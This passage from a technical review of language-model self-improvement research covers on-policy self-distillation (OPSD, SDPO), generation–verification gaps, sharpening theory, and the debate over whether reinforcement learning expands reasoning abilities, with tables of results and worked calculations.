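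Suppose the student has written "6x" and gives "+" a probability of 0.7 and "−" 0.3. The same model might give "+" a probability of 0.98 when its prompt contains the solution. Training then raises the student's score for "+" and lowers its score for "−".

For a problem x, a reference solution y* and a student's attempt ŷ, the loss is the average over all positions n of

KL( p₀(· | x, y*, ŷ₍<n₎) ‖ p(· | x, ŷ₍<n₎) )

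Here ŷ₍<n₎ is the part of the attempt before position n. The student's distribution is p, and the teacher's is p₀, which comes from a copy of the model frozen before training. Zhao and colleagues found that freezing the teacher made training more stable. Unlike the teacher in AlphaGo Zero, a frozen teacher doesn't improve along with the student.

They trained on up to 30,000 mathematics problems and tested the models on three mathematics competitions, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. Qwen3 models can write a long draft with checks and revisions before answering (thinking mode), or they can answer more directly. Thinking mode was off for the student's training attempts and on for the teacher's prompt and the tests. The table gives average accuracy.

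| Model | Before | Trained on the solutions | GRPO, best | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The gain is clear only for the smallest model. Each competition has 30 problems, so consistently solving one more problem would raise the average by 1.1 points. For the two larger models, OPSD's best scores beat GRPO's by less than that.

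OPSD used much less compute, though, with one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. With GRPO, the models also learned nothing from many problems, because all eight attempts got the same reward. Training directly on the solutions made all three models worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' concise style, which led the models to reason less during the tests.

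Forward KL worked better than reverse KL here. On AIME 2025, forward KL raised the smallest model's accuracy from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 steps. Reverse KL raised it to only 37.5%, and accuracy had fallen to 35.0% by step 100.

Zhao and colleagues also had to limit how much each possible token could add to the loss. Without this clipping, differences in style produced larger corrections than differences in mathematics, and accuracy collapsed. But clipping can make the loss favour a student that is more certain than its teacher. Suppose the teacher gives two phrases a probability of 0.5 each, and the student gives them 0.99 and 0.01. In natural logarithms, their contributions to the forward KL are −0.34 and +1.96. Capping each contribution at 0.05 reduces the second to 0.05 and the total to −0.29, which is lower than the zero a perfect copy of the teacher would get.

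Other groups used different kinds of context. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). For programming problems, the teacher's prompt contains a successful attempt by the same model and any error messages from running the student's program. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hübotter and colleagues claimed a 7.6-point advantage over GRPO on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems.

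### Extra information or extra computation?

The OPSD teacher has the student's initial weights and doesn't search, vote or write a draft. It does a little more computation than the student because it also processes the solution, but its intended advantage is the information in that solution. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a more powerful language model had already done the long computation needed to write the training solutions.

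SDPO uses both. The model writes several attempts, which is extra computation, and the programming tests supply outside information by showing which ones work.

Could a model do without the outside information and write its own context? Suppose it draws a context c with probability p(c|x), adds it to the prompt and uses the resulting predictions as the teacher. The law of total probability says that for the first token a of the answer,

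p(a|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(a|x, c)

The left-hand side is the student's prediction, and the right-hand side is the teacher's prediction averaged over all the contexts the model might draw. The two are equal if the model's probabilities are coherent, meaning they obey this law.

Suppose the model writes a proposed solution before it has to give a one-token answer. The proposal ends in 7 with probability 0.6 and in 9 with probability 0.4. The table shows the probability that the model then answers 7.

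| Proposed solution | Probability of drawing it | Coherent model | Incoherent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in 7 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Ends in 9 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Without a proposal, both models answer 7 with a probability of 0.60. In the coherent model, a proposal of 7 raises this probability by 0.30 and a proposal of 9 lowers it by 0.45. Weighted by how often each proposal occurs, the changes are +0.18 and −0.18, so they cancel out. Every proposal gives the student a correction, but the slope of the loss averages to zero, so the student learns nothing.

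The incoherent model does learn something, because its average is 0.67. But this helps only if 7 is correct. The law guarantees that a coherent model won't change, but an incoherent one may not improve.

The argument is simplest for the first token. Later in the answer, some proposals fit what the student has already written better than others, so a coherent model would have to give the better-fitting ones more weight to recover its own prediction. If training keeps the original weights, the targets can differ from the student's predictions, but only because those weights don't account for what the student has already written.

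A model can also learn from its own proposals if some process selects among them. For example, if the teacher's prompt always includes 7 because 7 wins a majority vote, the target for 7 becomes 0.90 and the student becomes more confident in that answer, as in TTRL.

Language models are far from coherent, and turning on thinking mode alone can change their predictions. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) note that the initial loss would be zero if the teacher had the same weights, prompt, thinking mode and temperature as the student. In the usual OPSD set-up, the thinking modes differ, so the teacher can change the student even without a solution in the teacher's prompt.

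### Using the model's own solution

In *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision*, Li and colleagues avoid the need for outside solutions by selecting one from the model's own attempts. The model attempts each problem eight times. If at least half the attempts agree on an answer, a solution that reached it goes into the teacher's prompt as though it were a reference solution. The teacher then supplies targets for the attempts that reached a different answer. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems with thinking off.

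| Model | Before | Vote as a reward (TTRL) | GRPO with known answers | OPSD with given solutions | OPSD with the vote's solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.0 | 41.8 | 45.9 | 46.3 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.6 | 43.5 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 54.3 |

The model's own solutions worked at least as well as the given ones. In a check on 64 training problems, 87% of the winning answers were correct. With thinking on, the gains were only about two points, similar to those from ordinary OPSD.

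The method needed a whole solution in the teacher's prompt. When the teacher got only the winning answer, Qwen3-8B ended up below its starting accuracy. Requiring too much agreement among attempts also removed most of the gain. With a 90% threshold, all eight attempts have to agree, which leaves no disagreeing attempt to correct. The score was then 44.4, close to the starting value, compared with 58.6 at a 30% threshold.

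These figures come from single training runs. Li and colleagues also tested the models every 25 steps and reported the best result, so they used an answer key to choose when to stop, though not for the training itself.

A harness, the software that gives a model tools and manages its attempts, could also supply context. It adds outside information if it runs programs or looks things up. If it only sends the same model more questions, it adds computation, and the argument about coherence applies unless something selects among the replies. Adhinarta and colleagues list self-distillation with harnesses among the recent methods they didn't test.

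### Does it have to be the right solution?

If OPSD works by giving the teacher information about the problem, a solution to a different problem shouldn't help. Ichihara and colleagues tested this by giving the teacher such a solution, which they labeled as such in the prompt, and keeping the rest of the method the same. The table gives Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, with thinking off for both student and teacher.

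| Added to the teacher's prompt | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Solution to the same problem | 23.1 |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 26.1 |
| One algebra solution, the same every time | 28.5 |
| That solution with an error in it | 29.6 |
| A longer version of that solution | 26.0 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9 |
| Only the answer to the same problem | 15.3 |
| The solution to 1 + 1 | 4.3 |
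| Nothing | 0.8 |

Before training, the model's accuracy was 18.7%. Giving the teacher the problem's own solution raised it by 4.4 points, but giving it one unrelated algebra solution containing an error raised it by 10.9. So the improvement can't depend on the teacher knowing the answer. The kind of context does matter, because the physics solutions and the trivial sum made the model worse. A proper mathematical solution may lead the teacher to favour careful working, even if it solves a different problem.

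Each row comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two may not mean much. The last row is odd because a teacher with nothing extra in its prompt should start out almost identical to the student. The collapse to 0.8% must come from some other difference between them or from instability during training, not just from the missing solution.

Other groups have tested Qwen3-8B in similar set-ups, also with thinking off for both student and teacher. The table uses the same three competitions.

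| Study | Before | Problem's own solution | Another context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ichihara and colleagues | 20.4 | 31.1 | 41.4 (solutions to other problems) |
| Li and colleagues | 21.5 | 29.4 | 33.0 (the vote's solution) |
| Adhinarta and colleagues | 19.3 | 19.5 | 19.1 (solutions to other problems) |

The first two groups found large gains, while Adhinarta and colleagues found none. The difference is hard to explain. Adhinarta and colleagues averaged over four training runs, which makes their figures more reliable, but gains of 8 to 11 points in two separate studies are unlikely to be luck. The results probably depend on details of the training. The problem's own solution did not clearly beat the alternative in any of the three studies.

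Adhinarta and colleagues found large gains when the teacher was in thinking mode. The student's accuracy with thinking off rose from 19.3% to 44.6% when the teacher's prompt contained no solution, but only to 33.1% when it contained the correct one. Across the Qwen3 models they tested, students of thinking teachers wrote answers 2.7 to 5.8 times as long as before. They often added the marker that ends a thinking section, even though thinking was off. The students had learned to think in a mode meant for direct answers. They improved by doing more computation per question, so this is not amortisation.

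With thinking on during the tests, the score rose from 63.1 before training to between 64.5 and 65.3 afterwards, whether the teacher's prompt contained the right solution, a wrong one or none.

Zhang and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure what the solution adds. For each of 5,319 problems, they prepared six versions of the solution with the same final answer. The shortest gave only the answer, and the longest gave a complete reasoning trace averaging about 4,900 tokens. They used a thinking teacher with a student that trained on direct answers, then tested the student with thinking on.

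After 100 steps, Qwen3-1.7B had gained 1.8 points with no solution in the teacher's prompt and 1.7 points with a wrong answer. A polished solution gave the largest gain, 3.1 points. That is 1.3 points more than with no solution (95% interval 0.2 to 2.4), but the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the comparison of six versions. The longest version, the full trace, added only about 0.6 points over no solution, so more information didn't reliably help. In another model, SmolLM3-3B, the full trace added 2.0 points after 50 steps.

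The contents of the solution still had some effect. When Zhang and colleagues replaced two of the versions with texts of the same length about other problems, accuracy fell by about two points. This seems to contradict Ichihara and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues' replacements also included the other problem's answer. A wrong answer in place of the right one could mislead a teacher more than an example that the prompt clearly labels as belonging to a different problem.

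Zhang and colleagues suggest that OPSD mostly makes existing abilities easier to use. The gains were largest on problems that Qwen3-1.7B failed to solve in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time in thinking mode. Their suggestion fits most of the evidence. It also explains how a teacher without a solution can help. Thinking mode and direct answering use the same weights, so training one can affect the other.

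### Why it sometimes makes reasoning worse

Someone solving a hard problem alone might write "wait" and go back to check a step. A teacher whose prompt contains the solution has less reason to do this, so it gives words like "wait" a lower probability. A student trained to match the teacher may stop checking its work, although it still needs to because it isn't given the solution.

Kaur and colleagues (2026) proposed this explanation after finding that self-distillation harmed models in thinking mode. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that their teachers lowered the probability of words such as "wait", "but" and "check". However, this happened both when training helped and when it did harm. When they removed these words from the loss or reduced their weight, the student used them about as often as before and became no more accurate. The lower probability of these words therefore doesn't seem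 to explain the damage by itself.

The student's own attempts seem to matter more. Zhang and colleagues kept the same teacher and solutions but trained the student on long attempts in thinking mode instead of short, direct ones. After 50 steps, the performance of both Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM3-3B had fallen instead of risen.

To find the reason, they compared how much the teacher raised or lowered the probability of correct and incorrect attempts. With the full trace in its prompt, the teacher favoured correct attempts among direct answers but incorrect ones among thinking attempts. This might explain the drops in performance, but the two kinds of training also differed in length. The training loss covered only the first 1,024 tokens, which is all of a direct answer but only the start of a long one. When Zhang and colleagues extended the loss to 4,096 tokens, they found no clear improvement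 over the original at any stage of training.

### Gains that don't reach new problems

SDPO has a different problem. Its developers trained the model on every problem in LiveCodeBench, using half of each problem's tests, and then evaluated it on the same problems using all the tests. Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the training on half the problems and evaluated the model on the other half. The table shows the change in the percentage of problems solved after 200 steps, averaged over four runs.

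| Model | SDPO: training problems | SDPO: new problems | GRPO: new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +18.3 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO's programs also passed most tests that the model hadn't seen, as long as those tests belonged to training problems. Adhinarta and colleagues suggest this is because a correct program passes both old and new tests. The original evaluation therefore couldn't show whether the model had become better at programming or had just learned solutions to particular problems. SDPO also produced fewer distinct solutions to each training problem than GRPO, which supports the second explanation.

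SDPO did learn faster at first. After 80 steps, it was ahead of GRPO on the training problems for all three models, as its developers had reported. On the Qwen3 models, GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps.

The pattern was similar in science. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time, then tested it on that subject, three other sciences and software tool use. SDPO and GRPO improved accuracy in the training subject by similar amounts on average. But SDPO lowered accuracy in the other areas by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it by about one point. When the model trained on tool use instead, SDPO raised accuracy in the other areas slightly and GRPO lowered it slightly.

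An ideal self-teacher would multiply the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. If a student is right 40% of the time and the factor is 3, the teacher would be right 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6) = 67% of the time. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that training the student to copy such a teacher would initially change its weights in the same direction as reinforcement learning does.

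Real self-teachers did much worse. The researchers used cosine similarity to compare each method's first change to the weights with the change GRPO would make to improve results on new problems. Cosine similarity is 1 if two changes point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For Qwen3-8B in mathematics, the similarity was 0.12 for GRPO's own training and −0.16 for OPSD with the correct solution. On programming problems, it was 0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO.

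This measure is limited because it describes only a tiny first step. OPSD with a thinking teacher also had a negative similarity, yet it greatly improved Qwen3-8B's direct answers. A student can evidently become more accurate by adopting a different way of reasoning, even if its first step points away from the one reinforcement learning would take.

Adhinarta and colleagues conclude that using privileged information to improve reasoning remains an unsolved problem. This seems right for OPSD and SDPO as first published. The evidence from SmolLM3-3B suggests that a solution can provide some gain, but the larger gains came from thinking mode or just the presence of a suitable example. Adhinarta and colleagues studied only tasks whose answers a program can check, so their results are weaker evidence about context distillation, where the context may contain instructions or facts that the model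 can't infer on its own.

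## When a model's own judgement can improve it

A majority vote is a crude way for a language model to judge its own answers. One can also ask the model whether a solution is right, or measure the probability it gives that solution. Neither method needs an answer key, a program's tests or the rules of a game. Training on such judgements can help only if the model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them.

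### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, divide self-improvement into three steps. The model writes many answers to each question, scores them itself, and then trains on the ones with high scores. Let f(y|x) be the probability that model f gives answer y to question x, and let w(x,y) be 1 if the model accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Filtering changes the distribution of answers to

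f_w(y|x) ∝ f(y|x) · w(x,y)

The generation–verification gap is the improvement in average accuracy, J, from the filter alone:

gap = J(f_w) − J(f)

In an earlier example, a model got 40% of questions right, and a verifier accepted 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Two thirds of the accepted answers were right, so the gap is about 27 percentage points. If the model had started at 90%, the same verifier would have raised its accuracy to 96%, a gap of 6 points. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible on that question. The relative gap is 44% in the first case and 64% in the second.

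The gap is how much more accurate the model's filtered answers are than its unfiltered ones, measured before training. A student trained on the filtered answers may not fully match their accuracy. If it falls short by at most ε, training improves the model's accuracy by at least the gap minus ε. Filtering can only help if the model's answers to the same question vary in quality.

### Which models and tasks have a gap

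Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged every answer once. They tried several ways of judging. In one, they used the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". In another, the model wrote a justification before giving a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In a third, it compared answers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament.

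On the mathematics problem sets GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models had no gap or a negative one with nearly every method, even though they got some of the questions right. Larger models had a gap, but it was often small. In one comparison, three ways of judging each raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model by 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three raised it by 3.7.

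The relative gap grew steadily with the model's pretraining compute for some ways of judging, such as written justifications with scores. Song and colleagues conjecture that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the relative gap. The absolute gap showed no such trend, so larger models don't necessarily gain more points. When one model judged another's answers, a stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger writer narrowed it, presumably because a strong writer's mistakes are harder to spot.

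The table shows two tasks on which most models had no gap. Natural Questions contains trivia, and the sudoku puzzles used a 4 × 4 grid. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Qwen-2 model | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

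The trivia result makes sense if a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. The sudoku result is more surprising. Large sudoku puzzles are hard to solve but easy to check, yet only the largest models could improve their answers by checking them. Song and colleagues suggest that most models had seen people check mathematics during training but not sudoku, and so hadn't learned to check it.

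They also repeated the whole loop on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and the larger models didn't take noticeably longer. With the "Correct" method, this took only one round. The models became more accurate on a single attempt, but less likely to get a question right at least once in many attempts. A model that rejects its own rare correct answers would produce this pattern, because each round makes those answers rarer.

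Two of the models improved more in the first round than their gaps predicted. Song and colleagues traced the extra improvement to the trained models being better at stating their answers in the required format. In studies that only compare accuracy before and after training, this can look like better reasoning.

### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

In *The Future of Facts*, a more recent study, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) did find a gap for facts. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, by training them only on statements of each fact in different wordings. During training, they tested whether the models could state each fact when asked and whether they could tell a correct statement of it from an incorrect one.

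The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. With enough training the gap usually closed, but further training on unrelated facts opened it again, because the models forgot how to produce a fact before they forgot how to recognise it. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version, without training data showing that the old one was now wrong, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both answers as correct.

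Frontier models showed a similar pattern with real facts. GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When verifying scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. More reasoning did not meaningfully improve its recall or its overall ability to verify.

If the same rates applied to GPT 5.4's own answers, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. But Davidson and colleagues supplied the incorrect scores themselves, and a model's own mistakes are probably harder for it to reject, since it gave them enough probability to generate them. This may explain why Song and colleagues, whose models judged their own answers, found almost no gap on trivia. Davidson and colleagues didn't test whether filtering and retraining would help.

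### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give a mathematical account of what self-training can achieve. (This is a different group from the Huang and colleagues who trained PaLM on its own votes.) They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards answers it already rates highly. The rating is called a self-reward, and the simplest one is the logarithm of the probability that the original model π gives to the whole answer:

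r(y|x) = log π(y|x)

Calculating an answer's rating takes one pass through the network. Finding the answer with the highest rating is much harder, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. In the worst case the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve it, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The highest-rated answer is therefore a kind of hidden knowledge, determined by the weights but hard to extract from them.

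Greedy decoding, the obvious shortcut, picks the most likely token at each step, but it can miss the most likely complete answer. Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, two endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has probability 0.3. After B, one ending has probability 0.9, so that complete answer has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with A and therefore misses it.

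Greedy decoding always finds the best answer in a single attempt if the model gives that answer a probability above one half. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and none of these can exceed 1, so each token of the best answer must also have a probability above one half when its turn comes. No other token can be more likely at that step, so greedy decoding follows the best answer to the end. Training therefore only has to raise the best answer's probability above one half, rather than all the way to 1.

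One way to get there is to draw N answers to each question, keep the one with the highest probability under the original model, and train on it. Another is to use the self-reward in reinforcement learning, with a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model. The ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

π(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, this squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become about 0.69 and 0.31. A smaller β sharpens the distribution further.

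### The cost of rare answers

Best-of-N training can only select an answer the model writes. If the best answer has probability p, the chance that N attempts include it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The table shows how many attempts give a 95% chance of including it.

| Probability of the best answer | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 |

To measure this difficulty over a whole set of questions, Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient:

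C = E[1/π(y*|x)]

Here y* is the model's most likely answer to question x, and the average is over all the questions. If the most likely answer has a probability of 0.5 on half the questions and 0.0001 on the rest, C is about 5,000. A low C means good coverage, but C can be very large even if only a minority of questions have a most likely answer with a very low probability.

Their lower bound applies to any method that learns about the original model only by drawing answers and looking up their probabilities. Suppose the sharpened model has to give the best answer a probability above one half on all but a fraction ε of the questions. For some classes of models Π, the total number of answers drawn must then be at least about

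m ≳ C · log|Π| / (ε² · (1 + log(C/ε)))

where |Π| is the number of models in the class. Best-of-N training nearly achieves this. With probability at least 1 − ρ, it gives the best answer a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of the questions, using

m = O(C · log(|Π|/ρ) · log(1/δ) / (δ · ε²))

Both formulas grow roughly in proportion to C. Halving the permitted share of failures requires roughly four times as many answers, because the method needs more questions and more attempts at each one.

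The average of 1/π(y*|x) is C, so at most a fraction ε of the questions have a value above C/ε. On the rest, the best answer has a probability of at least ε/C, so (C/ε) · log(1/δ) attempts per question are enough to draw it at least once with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

Some methods relax these requirements. Choosing the number of attempts separately for each question reduces the factor of 1/ε² to 1/ε. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely answers can work without good coverage if the models have enough mathematical structure, though the main example is far simpler than a real language model. The guarantee for best-of-N training also assumes that some model in the class can reproduce the selected answers, which isn't always true.

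### Likelier answers and true answers

These theorems guarantee that the model will give its most likely answer more often, whether or not that answer is correct. If the answer is a common misconception, sharpening makes the model repeat it more reliably. Whether sharpening helps in practice depends on how well the probability the model assigns to an answer predicts whether the answer is correct.

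Huang and colleagues tested this with seven models on six tasks, which covered mathematics, logic and university science. For each question, they drew up to 50 answers and kept the most likely one. This beat ordinary random sampling for every combination of model and task. Compared with greedy decoding, every model improved on at least one task and every task had at least one model that improved, but some combinations got worse. Most of the gains came from the first 10 or 20 answers.

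In some cases accuracy fell as the number of attempts rose. One cause was that a weak model's probability for an answer was a poor guide to whether it was correct. The other was that every extra token lowers an answer's probability, so the most likely answer can be one that skips the working, as happened with GPT-3.5 on school arithmetic.

Majority voting generally produced larger gains. This may be partly because it combines different solutions that reach the same answer. If ten solutions ending in 7 each have a probability of 4% and one ending in 9 has a probability of 6%, the most likely solution ends in 9. But the model answers 7 at least 40% of the time, and a vote would reflect this.

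Training on the selected answers also improved accuracy. Phi3.5-Mini, a small model, had relative gains of 19% on MATH, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on GSM8K over greedy decoding by the original model. Mistral-7B gained 9% on MATH, with a margin of error of more than 5 points. These figures somewhat overstate the gains, because the researchers chose combinations that had done well without training and reported the best point in each run. Still, they show that a trained model can get some of the benefit of fifty attempts from a single one.

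### What a student can absorb

Fifty attempts can run in parallel, since none depends on the result of another. To learn from them, the student only needs to change which solution it tends to write, and it can still write that solution step by step. Each attempt takes about as long as before, so the saving comes from making one attempt instead of fifty.

The steps of a solution have to be done in order when each may need the result of the one before. A network has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so one pass allows a fixed number of consecutive steps, however much each layer does at once. Writing out the working adds more passes, so the number of steps can grow with the problem. Huang and colleagues, citing theoretical work by Malach (2023) and by Li and colleagues (2024), conclude that training can't in general compress these consecutive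 steps into a single pass.

Some long calculations can be done in fewer sequential steps than they appear to need. To follow a card through 1,024 shuffles, one can combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten stages instead of 1,024. A deep enough network might learn such a shortcut. But a computer program in which every instruction depends on the previous result may have no shortcut, and a fixed number of layers won't be enough for a long enough program.

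This fits the earlier experiments on PaLM. After training, a single written solution to a GSM8K problem was about as accurate as a vote over 32 solutions had been before. Direct answers without working were still far less accurate.

### Does training only concentrate what was already there?

Sharpening can't favour an answer that the model never produces. Reinforcement learning with an outside check on the answers has a better source of feedback, but it still learns from the model's own attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether this training teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them better at finding solutions they could already produce.

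They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In practice, one draws n answers to a problem, counts the c correct ones, and calculates the chance that a random set of k includes at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

If one answer out of four is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Unlike ordinary accuracy, pass@k at a large k gives credit for solutions that a model rarely finds.

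Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves eight of them 90% of the time and the other two never. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 72%, but its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 80%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models were better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

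Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had found at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of 25 such problems. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, because a guessed program is very unlikely to pass all its tests. The researchers also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found them about as likely as the base model's own more likely solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

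*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong with greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. The model from before this training solved all 29 when given 64 random attempts at each.

Distillation from a stronger model had a different effect. A Qwen model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model, however many attempts each was given. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got a similar effect with very little outside help in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. So in each of three rounds, they picked about 20 problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then continued with reinforcement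 learning.

Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Reinforcement learning can evidently build on solutions once something else has made them reachable. But the new solutions came from a teacher, so the result doesn't show that a model can expand its own abilities.

### Experiments that report new abilities

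The strongest replies to Yue and colleagues come from experiments that control what a model sees before reinforcement learning. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model individual functions but withheld their combinations. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), reinforcement learning then helped the model learn to apply one function to the result of another, and this skill carried over to new settings.

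*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used pass@k to test a similar claim. If a model had learned the separate skills before reinforcement learning, its lead over the version without reinforcement learning kept growing up to 512 attempts. If it had instead memorised the combined task, the version without reinforcement learning caught up within about 32 attempts. So the same reinforcement learning data could produce either the pattern Yue and colleagues found or its opposite, depending on what the model had learned first.

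Reinforcement learning also helped models solve longer problems. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models trained on chains of three functions were tested on unfamiliar chains of two to eight. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored about 40 points higher on average than models that had only learned to copy worked examples, though the difference was small on familiar combinations. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers than they had trained on and to build expressions with unfamiliar structures.

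Other experiments found much less. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills, without problems that combined them, often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed on the combined problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) offers an explanation. Training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

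This doesn't explain every failure. *Select and Improve* (2026) did apply reinforcement learning to combined problems, with three to five parts each, but the model improved only if it had already seen some worked examples with two parts. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible reason is that a model with no practice at combining skills almost never solves a three-part problem, so it gets almost no reward to learn from.

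A simple calculation shows how much starting success matters. Suppose a model knows every skill it needs, but when a problem combines those skills, it carries out each step correctly only 30% of the time. It solves 9% of two-step problems, which is enough for reinforcement learning to work, but only about one in 15,000 eight-step problems, so an experimenter would conclude that it can't solve them. If training on two-step problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve 43% of eight-step problems, provided the improvement carries over to them.

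Training only made the model in this example more reliable at steps it could already take, yet it now solves problems that it would practically never have solved before. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts even an untrained one would eventually write a correct solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and base their case on numbers of attempts that are feasible in practice, and by that standard the model has gained a new ability.

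Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of problems. Yue and colleagues used standard tests on which base models often succeed within a few hundred attempts, which left little room to detect new abilities from reinforcement learning at large k. The controlled experiments are better evidence of what reinforcement learning can do, because they tested combinations or lengths that the starting model had hardly any chance of getting right. Yue and colleagues' results better reflect its usual effect on mathematics models up to 2025.

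Tools may also matter. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to search for information over several rounds. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained model solved 81 within 64 attempts and its base model solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the base model didn't, and missed one that the base model solved. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which weren't part of the training, each model solved three that the other didn't. The comparison with a model trained to imitate expert searches is more convincing. The model trained by reinforcement solved nine questions that the imitating model didn't, and missed only one that the imitating model solved.

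In nearly all these experiments, reinforcement learning relied on an outside check of the model's answers. A model with only its own judgement is at a disadvantage because it may reject the rare correct attempt it could have learned from. Over Song and colleagues' repeated rounds, models became more likely to succeed on the first attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. This suggests that self-judgement mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do.

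## What information extra computation adds

AlphaZero didn't violate the data processing inequality, which limits only Shannon information. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from a given position, so the answer has zero entropy and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0.

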